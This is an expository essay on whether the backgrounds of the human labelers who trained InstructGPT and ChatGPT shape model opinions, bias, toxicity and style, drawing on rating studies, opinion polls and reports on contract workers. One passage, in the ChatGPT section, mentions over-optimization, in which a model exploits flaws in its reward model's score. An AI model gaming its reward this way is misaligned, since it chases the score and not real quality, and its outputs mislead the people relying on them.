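The held-out test has a similar weakness. GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all, so people with very different values could agree that InstructGPT was better. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

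*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also questions whether the average labeler is the right target. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, it suggests giving more weight to labelers who belong to that group. Suppose 28 labelers preferred response A and 12 preferred response B. If the 12 belonged to such a group and each counted three times, B would win by 36 to 28. OpenAI would have needed to know who belonged to the group and to get their judgments on the relevant prompts, which is hard with one labeler per prompt.

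### When people disagree with themselves

So far we have assumed that each labeler has a stable opinion, which pooling could lose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many judgments in preference datasets don't reflect a stable opinion. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answer questions they have no view about, or make up a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

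In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues also use *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rated how harmful various prompts are. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to much the same request in different words. For three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

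Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted result is about pooling people's ratings. They gave each person in PluriHarms an inconsistency ratio, which compares how much the person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

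It's unclear how the 18.6% relates to the counts in their appendix, where they repeatedly drew five people at random and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The percentage would match 17 of about 91 prompts, or both counts combined, 28 of about 150. If it combines them, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts.

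The ratio may also reflect real differences between prompts, since a theme can include both mild and appalling ones. Someone who rates a worried parent's question about self-harm at 5 and a request for methods at 95 is drawing a sensible distinction but gets a high ratio because the ratings vary so much within the theme, while someone who rates everything on the subject at 90 gets a low one. That could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, and it would mean that filtering by this ratio selects for strict judges.

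Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better statistical models of noise, for example with separate parameters for each person, could deal with the problem. They reply that an answer with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from an opinion that depends on wording, and that errors leaning towards "harmless" don't cancel out. They also argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks. They concede that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, which is reasonable to train on. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

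The finding applies only partly to InstructGPT. Its labelers compared answers side by side, which is easier than placing a single prompt on a 100-point scale, and they could ask the researchers about hard cases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, as must often have been the case in OpenAI's data. The worry is greater for sensitive prompts, where OpenAI usually relied on a single judgment from one person, while the simulation used five people. Ouyang and colleagues report how often labelers agreed with each other, but not how often a labeler would have ranked the same answers the same way a second time. Some of the 27% disagreement between training labelers may therefore come from inconsistency in individual labelers' own judgments.

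## Whether the labelers' backgrounds show in the models' behaviour

If InstructGPT leans towards one side of an argument, its labelers are only one possible cause. Ouyang and colleagues list the people whose preferences went into the data under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" The training labelers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons, and the researchers told them what to look for. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, so they largely decided which subjects came up. Some customers may have wanted answers that were bad for their own users, such as ones that keep people on a website for longer.

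The customers were also an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI picked API users from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. This tilted the customer base towards people the company already knew. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that these customers represent everyone who uses language models, let alone everyone the models affect.

GPT-3 had also picked up opinions from internet text before any labeler saw its answers. If InstructGPT wrote better essays for gun control than against it, the labelers might have ranked those essays higher because they agreed with them, or marked down angrier essays on the other side because of the researchers' rules about harm. Customers might have asked for more essays on one side, or GPT-3 might already have written better essays for gun control before the labelers' work. Most studies examine finished models, in which these influences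 are mixed together.

### What a team screened for sensitivity produced

OpenAI chose its labelers partly for their ability to notice harmful content, so their influence might show in how offensive the models are. The researchers tested this by having the models continue sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection, and scoring the results with an automatic tool, the Perspective API. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when told to be respectful. Labelers also rated the continuations that three 175-billion-parameter models wrote for 1,729 of these openings, and their ratings showed the same pattern.

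InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful, but this is weak evidence that the labelers' sensitivity reached the model. InstructGPT was also more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic, and a model that had simply learned to follow instructions would produce both results, whoever had trained it. Its behavior without any such instruction would be a better sign of the labelers' own standards, and in that case the two models were about equally toxic. One reason may be that labelers prioritized helpfulness when they produced the training data.

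The supervised model, which had learned only from demonstrations, was the least toxic of the three. But labelers also liked its continuations least and thought they fit the openings worst. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or broken text, which is rarely offensive.

The tests for social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, use pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a person's gender. If a model gives one sentence of a pair the relative probability p, the researchers' measure is the entropy in bits:

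H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H measures how strongly a model prefers one sentence over the other, regardless of which one it prefers. It is 1 when the model has no preference and falls as the preference grows. A model that gives 90% probability to the stereotyped sentence scores 0.47, and so does a model that gives 90% to the sentence that reverses the stereotype.

InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 by this measure, and an instruction to be respectful made it look more biased. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the preferences. They think the instructed models were simply more certain of their answers, whether or not those answers were stereotyped. So the bias tests don't show whether screening made the model fairer.

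### Comparing models with American opinion polls

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study on the subject, compares models' answers with those of the American public rather than those of labelers. The researchers put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Pew publishes the answers to its polls with details about the respondents, so the researchers could compare each model with 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, widowed people or people over 65.

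A model answers such a question by giving each lettered option a probability. The researchers left out the option to refuse, rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1, and compared the result with how a group had answered. Their score is

alignment = average over questions of [ 1 − W / (N − 1) ].

N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one set of answers into the other. A score of 1 means the two sets match perfectly.

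Suppose 40% of a group answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A model that always answers "a great deal" would have to move 30% of its probability one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps to match them. W is then 1, and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.83, although it favours no answer. A model can therefore score higher by spreading its probability across the options.

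The table compares davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained only on internet text, with text-davinci-003, the newest of OpenAI's instruction-following models in the study.

| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
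| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

In this study, the newer model matched every group in the table less well than GPT-3 did, but the match declined less for liberals and the wealthy. The gap in match between liberals and the very conservative grew from 0.002 to 0.060. People often cite the study for the finding that human feedback moved models towards liberal, wealthy and educated Americans, which is true only relative to other groups.

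Much of the general decline probably comes from the models' certainty. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put over 99% of its probability on one answer. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a rate no large group of people reaches. When the researchers instead compared models with each group's most common answers, text-davinci-003 came close to liberals and moderates. Reinforcement learning can turn a modest majority preference among labelers into near-unanimous answers from a model, so such answers are not evidence that the labelers nearly all agreed.

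Santurkar and colleagues write that the groups whose opinions are closest to those of OpenAI's models "line up with the demographics of the crowdworkers" in the InstructGPT paper, whom they describe as mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and educated. They add in a footnote, which later writers tend to leave out, that this doesn't establish that their method can recover the labelers' demographics, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the data or the workers behind its commercial models.

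The evidence that the models match the labelers is also limited. OpenAI's survey didn't ask about politics, income or religion, three of the traits on which the models stood out. Education does fit, since nearly all the respondents had degrees. No respondent was over 65, and every model in the study represented people that old badly. But that included models never trained on human feedback, so the internet text they all learned from is the simpler explanation.

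A larger difficulty is that Pew's polls cover only people in the United States, and only 3 of the 18 labelers who gave a nationality were American. If the labelers had given InstructGPT views typical of educated young people in Manila or Dhaka, the study could not have detected this, because it had no such group to compare the model with. It might instead have found that the model resembled whichever Americans gave the most similar answers.

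AI21's models offer a partial check because OpenAI didn't train them. AI21's version with human feedback stayed much closer to the models without it than OpenAI's did, but it differed from AI21's older j1-grande in the same direction. J1-grande matched the very conservative better than liberals by 0.019, while the newer model matched liberals better by 0.010. The shift is small, but if human feedback caused it, OpenAI's forty labelers can't be the explanation.

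### What a multiple-choice test leaves open

Few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. Santurkar and colleagues call it an open question whether a liberal tilt in answers to such questions would also appear in a conversation or an essay. They cite some studies that found similar tilts in other settings, but think the matter needs more research.

Developers encourage models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, yet models trained on human feedback refused to answer as little as 1% to 2% of the time in this multiple-choice test. If a user asked the same model about abortion in ordinary words, it might summarize both positions instead. The researchers' conclusions held when they changed the wording of the prompts and the order of the options, but these checks don't show whether the multiple-choice format itself affected the results.

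The models' opinions also aren't very consistent across topics. The group whose opinions were closest to text-davinci-003's overall was the closest on only 57.5% of topics, and on religion the model's answers aligned with those of conservatives. Telling models to answer as a member of a given group usually brought their answers closer to that group's, but they still represented some groups better than others.

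A more recent study of content moderation makes it even harder to infer a labeler's background from a finished model. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) treats a language model as one more person rating the same posts and calculates which human raters the model most resembles. It compares models with the ten largest groups of raters in one dataset, each defined by a combination of three traits. On that dataset, the groups most similar to the model differed from one model to the next.

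### The shift towards American opinion

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, avoided two of these limits by comparing models with people in seven countries and by examining the same models before and after training on instructions and preferences. Their opinion test used 245 survey questions that people in all seven countries had answered.

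After this training, the models agreed more with Americans relative to people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Meta's original Llama 2 model agreed with Americans more than with Jordanians by 0.3 percentage points, and the chat version did so by 4.5. The gap between Americans and people in China grew from 1.4 points to 3.1. The original model agreed with Nigerians more than with Americans by 2.5 points, but the chat version agreed more with Americans by 3.5. Agreement with Americans did not change significantly relative to agreement with Germans or Australians.

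All four chat models in the study became more American in their opinions, but only Llama 2 Chat had learned from human preferences. The other three had learned from preferences generated by GPT-4, a later OpenAI model. People may still have influenced those three indirectly, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human feedback. But a model can evidently shift this way without any people ranking its answers, so American labelers may not be the cause. For InstructGPT, the labelers' nationalities in the survey would, if anything, predict the opposite shift.

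Ryan and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's preferences among countries carried over to the language model trained with it. They took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model used to train the chatbot Starling score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it scored the United States above 99.4% of the other countries. For the countries in Gallup's polls, its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll (1 would mean the same order).

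The chatbot didn't pick up these preferences. Its ranking of countries had little in common with the reward model's and closely resembled those of other chatbots built on the same base model, Mistral. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that don't come up during training, and that the language model keeps its base model's preferences on those subjects.

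The mix of prompts probably limited how much the labelers' opinions influenced InstructGPT. Even if every labeler had held the same view of arranged marriage, the reward model could learn it only from prompts where that view affected the ranking, and only 1.1% of the ranking prompts asked for a moral judgment. A general preference, such as one for politeness or hedging, could affect almost every ranking. Any influence the labelers had should therefore be easier to find in how InstructGPT writes than in the political views it expresses.

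The researchers used models that others had released, so they couldn't change one part of the training at a time. Their findings on English dialects point to the example answers as another source of bias. They gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game played by Americans, Indians and Nigerians and asked for the secret word. Mistral did about equally well with all three groups at first. Training on example answers, before any training on preferences, raised its accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian.

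### The word "delve"

ChatGPT became notorious for overusing certain words, such as "delve". Juzek and Ward look for the cause in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). One explanation they consider is that people who rated answers preferred those containing such words, and that reinforcement learning then made the words more common.

Their tests on Llama models were consistent with this. They suggest that hurried raters may judge an answer by its vocabulary, because noticing an impressive word takes less time than checking the content. They also think it more likely that raters were responding to academic writing in general, and that this preference spilled over into scientific texts.

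Their experiment with human evaluators gave a less clear result for "delve", the most famous of the overused words. People seemed to treat it differently from the others, perhaps because many had by then heard that it was a sign of machine-written text. If so, we can't learn how earlier raters felt about the word by asking people in 2024 whether they like it.

The study supports a link between human feedback and word choice, but not between word choice and the labelers' nationality. Juzek and Ward have the impression that ChatGPT and Llama overuse many of the same words, though they say nobody has checked this systematically. OpenAI and Meta probably didn't rely on the same few dozen people, so a shared habit would more likely come from a taste common among paid raters, or from the text both models learned from, than from the English of one country.

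### How far background predicts a rating

Labelers' backgrounds can show in a model's behaviour only if people from different backgrounds judge answers differently. Several recent studies have measured these differences and mostly found them to be real but small.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated the answers to five prompts on five scales, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. The researchers then estimated the effect of each of the raters' traits while holding the others constant.

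According to the researchers, men had 18% lower odds than women of calling an answer toxic. If women called 30% of answers toxic, men would call about 26% toxic. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of calling an answer emotionally aware. If White participants called 50% of answers emotionally aware, Black participants would call 59% emotionally aware. Conservatives also gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did.

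Most traits made no clear difference. The researchers report 14 comparisons on each of the five scales, or 70 in all, and only seven were statistically significant. All seven met a threshold of about 1%, at which chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one. Country (Germany or the United States) had no significant effect on any scale. That is relevant to OpenAI's international team, though Germany and the United States are much more alike than the United States and Bangladesh.

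Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, covered a wider range of countries. They searched for datasets of safety ratings that recorded both the raters' demographics and their countries, and found only eight. They sorted the raters into cultural zones, using a map that political scientists had drawn from surveys of values. The zones don't always follow geography. The Philippines is in the Latin American zone, so the Filipinos who answered OpenAI's survey would share a zone with Guatemalans.

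A rater's cultural zone helped to predict their ratings in six of the eight datasets, and age, gender and ethnicity also helped in six. Both kinds of information helped in PRISM, the international survey of chatbot preferences. But PRISM's participants rated answers in their own conversations, so people from different places may have given different ratings partly because they had asked about different things.

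The effects were again modest. Some raters are stricter than others, and the researchers calculated how much of this variation each set of traits explained. On average, cultural zone explained 5.1% and demographics 5.3%, so most of the variation was between people with the same recorded background. Even so, the researchers estimate that roughly 10% of the items were culturally sensitive. Developers who ignored culture when collecting ratings would probably mark these items as safe, although people with a particular set of values would find them unsafe.

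Age may deserve more attention than nationality or politics. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to pairs of chatbots and choose between them. They ranked 28 models for each group and compared these rankings with the overall one. A model's position shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. The model Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

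Some movement in the rankings is bound to be chance, since many of the models were nearly tied. Chance doesn't easily explain why age made the largest difference, because the groups were of similar size. But the participants chose their own topics, and older people may have asked for different things. The researchers also work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and benefits if developers decide they need representative samples. Still, 14 of the 19 people in OpenAI's survey were under 35, so it would be worth checking whether age influenced InstructGPT.

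*Beyond Demographics* (2025) is the clearest null result. It tests on five datasets whether language models can learn to predict how a particular person will rate a text. Giving the models the person's demographics wasn't enough. They did much better with examples of the same person's earlier ratings, so they mostly learned individual behavior. All the raters were in the United States, so differences between countries again remain untested.

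The null result doesn't show that the choice of labelers is unimportant, because predicting one person's rating is much harder than predicting a group's average. Suppose that cultural background explains 5.1% of the variation in strictness and that there are two equally large groups. If d is the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations across all raters, then

(d/2)² = 0.051, so d ≈ 0.45.

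The average member of the stricter group would then be stricter than about 68% of the other group. That difference is too small to predict reliably what any individual will say. But a company that hired labelers only from the stricter group would get noticeably stricter data on average than if it hired only from the other, and the reward model learns from the whole team's data.

### The experiment that would settle it

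A developer could test how labelers' backgrounds affect a model by hiring two groups with different backgrounds, giving them the same prompts, answers and instructions, and training a separate copy of the model on each group's judgments. Any consistent difference between the copies would have to come from the labelers. The developer would also need to repeat this with two randomly assembled groups to see how much the models differ by chance alone.

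Ali and colleagues came close to doing this with their ratings of chatbot answers. They trained separate models on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each group in a pair. They repeated each comparison on seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results.

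Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers about 5 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. The effects were specific to particular traits. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more emotionally aware than those trained on men's.

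These differences are small next to those that came from technical choices in the same study:

| What differed in training | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Training on all the ratings, or no training | 0.242 |
| Two training algorithms, DPO and GRPO, on the same data | 0.139 |
| The average of all raters, or only the first rater's score | 0.083 |
| A five-point scale, or agree and disagree only | 0.044 |
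| Women's ratings, or men's | 0.035 |

OpenAI had a single labeler rank the answers to most prompts, which is roughly like using one rater's score per answer. In this study, using one rater's score made more than twice as much difference as the raters' gender.

Conservatives and Black participants had given the answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Perhaps a model changes less when its raters are already satisfied with most answers. Or GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may be closer to those White liberals would give. It agreed with human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 answers, but if its errors favored one group's taste, they could easily create a gap of 5 points. It would have been better to have judges from both groups score the models' answers.

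The two groups didn't rate quite the same material either. Each participant rated five items drawn at random from a pool of about 1,760, so the 138 Black participants gave only 690 ratings on each scale. With equal numbers in both groups, only about a third of the items rated by one group would also have been rated by the other. Random draws shouldn't favor either group, but they add noise. Repeating the training on seven models doesn't remove that noise, because all seven learned from the same people's ratings. Ali and colleagues don't report a comparison between randomly assembled groups, so it's hard to tell how much of a 0.035 difference could come from who happened to take part.

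They also didn't train models by country, which would have been the comparison closest to the question about InstructGPT. OpinionGPT, an existing set of models, does include nationality. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), it has eleven versions, each trained on text from a single demographic group, such as answers from a Reddit forum where people ask Germans questions. But the forums have different questions and rules, so a difference between two versions could come from the topics as easily as from the people.

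OpenAI's researchers couldn't group the labelers by nationality or age because the demographic survey was anonymous, and they couldn't match its answers to anyone's rankings. Otherwise, OpenAI could have run a small version of the experiment with little extra work, since it had already divided its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on different combinations of them.

The team may also have been too small to reveal a difference between groups. If two groups of 20 labelers differed in strictness by the 0.45 standard deviations calculated above, comparing their averages would detect the difference at the usual 5% threshold only about three times in ten. To detect it eight times in ten, OpenAI would have needed about 73 labelers in each group, almost four times as many in total as it hired.

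## What carried over to ChatGPT and what OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI said in its November 2022 launch post that it trained ChatGPT partly on the InstructGPT dataset, which it converted into a dialogue format and mixed with newly written conversations. This doesn't show that the InstructGPT labelers themselves worked on ChatGPT, because OpenAI could reuse their answers without hiring them again.

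### Which data OpenAI reused

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in the same three steps as InstructGPT, but with conversations instead of single prompts. For the first step, people whom OpenAI calls "AI trainers" wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could see a model's suggestions as they wrote. OpenAI then combined these conversations with the InstructGPT dataset.

The launch post doesn't explain the conversion. The simplest method would be to treat each prompt as a user's message and the labeler's answer as the reply, so the request for a sentence with "serendipity" and the labeler's sentence about Margaret and Tom would become a two-message conversation. Prompts with several worked examples would make less natural conversations, since few people start a chat by giving four labeled tweets and asking for a label on a fifth.

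OpenAI mentions the mixing only in its account of supervised fine-tuning, so "the InstructGPT dataset" most likely means the demonstrations. For the reward model, OpenAI says it collected new comparisons. It took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. OpenAI may also have added the rankings from the InstructGPT project, but it doesn't say so in the post.

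It's also unclear what share of the mixture the old demonstrations made up. The InstructGPT paper lists 12,725 for training. If the trainers wrote the same number of new replies, the labelers' demonstrations would make up half of the total, and if they wrote 100,000, about 11%. OpenAI gives no figure, and its InstructGPT dataset may have grown after the paper.

The labelers may also have influenced ChatGPT through the model it was built from. OpenAI started with a model in its GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022, but didn't identify the model in its launch post. If OpenAI had already trained that model on the InstructGPT data, the labelers' work influenced ChatGPT even before OpenAI mixed that data with the new dialogue data.

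### Faults that OpenAI traced to its training data

OpenAI wrote in the launch post that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". It also blamed over-optimization, which means training the language model to raise its reward model score until it exploits flaws in that score. Developers rarely say so directly that a preference of their raters affected a model.

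The InstructGPT demonstrations are an unlikely source of this long-windedness because most of them were short, even though many of those tasks only needed a short answer. Rankings are a more plausible cause, because a trainer who would never write six paragraphs might still be impressed by an answer that long.

The demonstrations could easily have caused a different fault, which is making up facts. OpenAI says that supervised training can mislead a model because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while labelers write demonstrations from their own knowledge. Suppose a labeler writes the correct founding year of a small college. If GPT-3 had never learned the year, it has no way to derive it. It may instead learn to answer such questions with a confident date, and make one up for the next college. The labeler has done nothing wrong, and a more careful or more diverse team would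 cause the same problem.

ChatGPT also usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. InstructGPT's labelers skipped prompts when the task was very unclear, so their demonstrations probably included few examples of asking for clarification. ChatGPT's AI trainers may have skipped such prompts too, or they may have preferred replies that attempted an answer.

The InstructGPT data probably fitted OpenAI's new aims least well on refusals. InstructGPT's labelers had put helpfulness first, but by the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI was trying to make the model refuse inappropriate requests. The training mixture could therefore have contained newer refusals alongside some answers written under the earlier priorities, unless OpenAI removed those answers.

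### Whether the same people worked on both

In the launch post, OpenAI didn't say how many AI trainers there were, where they lived, or how it chose them. The post's acknowledgements include at least nine of the InstructGPT paper's authors, among them Long Ouyang, so there was clear continuity among the researchers. There is no such evidence for the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues had thanked their labelers by name, but OpenAI didn't identify anyone as a trainer in the ChatGPT post.

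Some InstructGPT labelers probably also worked on ChatGPT, since OpenAI had already kept some of its summarization labelers on for InstructGPT. It would have had good reason to keep people who already knew its researchers and their standards. But even if all forty stayed, they could have been a small part of a larger group, so the percentages from the 2022 survey can't be used to describe ChatGPT's trainers.

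### The reviewers of 2023

In February 2023, after users complained that ChatGPT was politically biased, OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, which calls the people who rate ChatGPT's answers "reviewers". These reviewers followed written guidelines to rate possible answers to a range of example inputs, and the model generalized from their ratings to inputs they had not seen.

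Some of the guidelines were specific, such as not completing requests for illegal content, and others were broad, such as not taking a position on controversial topics. OpenAI met weekly with the reviewers to answer questions and clarify the guidance. These meetings seem much like the InstructGPT project's chat room.

In the guidelines, OpenAI also told reviewers not to favor any political group. It published the portion on political and controversial topics and wrote that any biases that emerged anyway "are bugs, not features". It promised clearer instructions on controversial figures and themes.

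An instruction like this can stop a reviewer from deliberately rewarding one side, but it does less to resolve disagreements over what is neutral. A summary of the abortion debate might give each side three arguments but call one side's claims "concerns" and the other's "rights". One reviewer may find it balanced while another finds it slanted, and both can sincerely believe they are following the rule. If most reviewers find it balanced, their reviews won't correct the slant.

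OpenAI seems to have recognized this, because it named the reviewers' demographics as another possible source of bias. It said it was "working to share aggregated demographic information about our reviewers" without violating privacy rules and norms.

A limited search found no such breakdown as of October 2026. OpenAI had said only that it was working on one, without giving a date, and may have published it somewhere obscure. But *Decoding Alignment*, the 2025 survey of developers, still described OpenAI's labelers with the percentages from the InstructGPT paper.

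Data on reviewers' age, gender and nationality would also have addressed only part of the complaint. Users were accusing ChatGPT of political bias, and a table like the one from 2022 contains nothing about politics. OpenAI would have had to ask reviewers how they vote or where they place themselves politically, which raises a more serious privacy problem.

### Altman on choosing raters

A month later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed completely that a company's employees can affect a system's bias. But he said he was most nervous about the bias of the human feedback raters, and that choosing them was the part "we understand the least well".

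In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was still working out how to select raters, how to verify that they were a representative sample, and how to use "different ones for different places". It had not yet built the means to do any of this.

The last two of these aims lead to different products. A representative sample of the world would give OpenAI one set of preferences for training one default model, so a Kenyan user would get the same model as a Norwegian. With separate raters for each place, the two users could get different models, but OpenAI would have to decide what counts as a place and what to do for minorities within it.

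Fridman suggested that a rater's skill matters more than their social category, including the ability to empathize with other people's experience. Altman called that "a big one". He said he often asks people in interviews to make the best case for a belief they strongly disagree with, and that many can't even pretend to. This would make an interesting screening exercise for labelers, because someone who did it well might judge an essay fairly whatever their own politics, though the researchers would still have to decide whether the argument was any good. The InstructGPT test asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, but it didn't ask them to argue for views they rejected.

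### Workers often confused with the labelers

*Time* magazine's January 2023 investigation drew attention to a different group of workers. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text snippets to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. According to Perrigo, the workers labeled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a detector to filter toxic text out of ChatGPT's output before users saw it. The detector could also help remove such text from the training data of future models. OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers helped develop a tool that tags problematic content, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023).

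The Sama workers' judgments could affect ChatGPT's limits, but they did little to shape its normal answers. The workers decided whether existing text was, say, hate speech, and a detector trained on their labels could only block a response or let it through. InstructGPT's labelers wrote answers and ranked alternatives, and a reward model learned from their rankings. If a user asked for a poem about autumn, those labelers' preferences could influence its tone, its length and whether it rhymed.

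The conditions also differed greatly. Sama paid its workers about $1.32 to $2 an hour after deductions, depending on seniority and performance. Perrigo based this on payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers. One of the four had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of sexual abuse. The work was so distressing that Sama ended its contract with OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. By contrast, InstructGPT's labelers saw little sensitive content, and those who answered OpenAI's survey were glad they had done the task.

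The two groups are easy to confuse because both worked for OpenAI through other companies, the Sama project overlapped with the release of InstructGPT, and *Time*'s headline mentions ChatGPT. Former Sama workers also say, fairly, that they worked on ChatGPT. One of them, Richard Mathenge, was among the 150 African workers who voted in May 2023 to set up a union of content moderators. That July, he and three former colleagues petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate how big technology companies outsource such work, as Perrigo reported in a later profile.

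The contractors who spoke to NBC News in May 2023 are closer to the InstructGPT labelers, since their feedback improved ChatGPT's responses. One of them, Alexej Savreux, a 34-year-old in Kansas City who had previously made fast food and hauled junk, had labeled photos and predicted what text an app should produce next. Pay started at $15 an hour, with no benefits.

Savreux and others had done such work for "the past few years", so some of them may have contributed to InstructGPT, though NBC's report doesn't connect them to it. The technology site TechSpot wrote at the time that OpenAI had hired over 1,000 remote contractors in the United States, Latin America and Eastern Europe. That list leaves out the Philippines and Bangladesh, the two countries with the most respondents in the 2022 survey. If it is complete, OpenAI had probably changed where it recruited. TechSpot also applied the $15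 rate to all of these contractors, but the figure came from NBC's report, which focused mainly on two.

By 2026, some of the work had become much more specialized. According to project documents obtained by Business Insider (2026), the data-labeling startup Handshake AI paid freelancers at least $50 an hour for an OpenAI project called Stagecraft. The freelancers had experience in fields such as agriculture, commercial flying and music composition, and created tasks that reflected real work in those fields. One contractor told the reporters that the freelancers all knew they were "basically training AI to replace us".

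| Group | What they did | Reported hourly pay | Connection to the InstructGPT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT labelers | Wrote and ranked answers | Not disclosed | They produced it |
| ChatGPT's AI trainers, 2022 | Wrote conversations and ranked replies | Not disclosed | OpenAI mixed the two datasets |
| Sama workers, 2021–2022 | Labeled toxic text for a detector | $1.32 to $2 | None known |
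| US contractors, 2023 | Gave feedback for ChatGPT | $15 and up | Unknown |
| Stagecraft freelancers, 2026 | Created tasks from specialized jobs | $50 and up | None known |

These groups may overlap. Savreux could well have been one of the AI trainers of 2022, for instance.

### Asking the public about written rules

The February 2023 post also said that many decisions about ChatGPT's defaults and limits should be made collectively. OpenAI had begun to look for ways to consult people other than its contractors. In May 2023, it announced grants for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. OpenAI asked, among other things, whether an AI system should by default reflect the median person in the world, in the user's country, or in the user's demographic group, or something else. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and OpenAI gave ten of them $100,000 each.

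Two years later, OpenAI ran a larger consultation of its own on the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the process. About 1,000 people took part. They lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and came originally from more than 50. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI published aggregated statistics about them.

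Without reading the Model Spec, each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For every prompt they saw four answers, one from GPT-4o and three that OpenAI had generated to represent different opinions. They ranked the answers, explained their rankings, scored criteria that OpenAI had written, and added their own.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and called this system the Model Spec Ranker. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Four answers form six pairs, so if OpenAI measured agreement by pairs, a typical participant ordered about five of the six as the ranker did, compared with the three expected from guessing.

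Agreement was particularly high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

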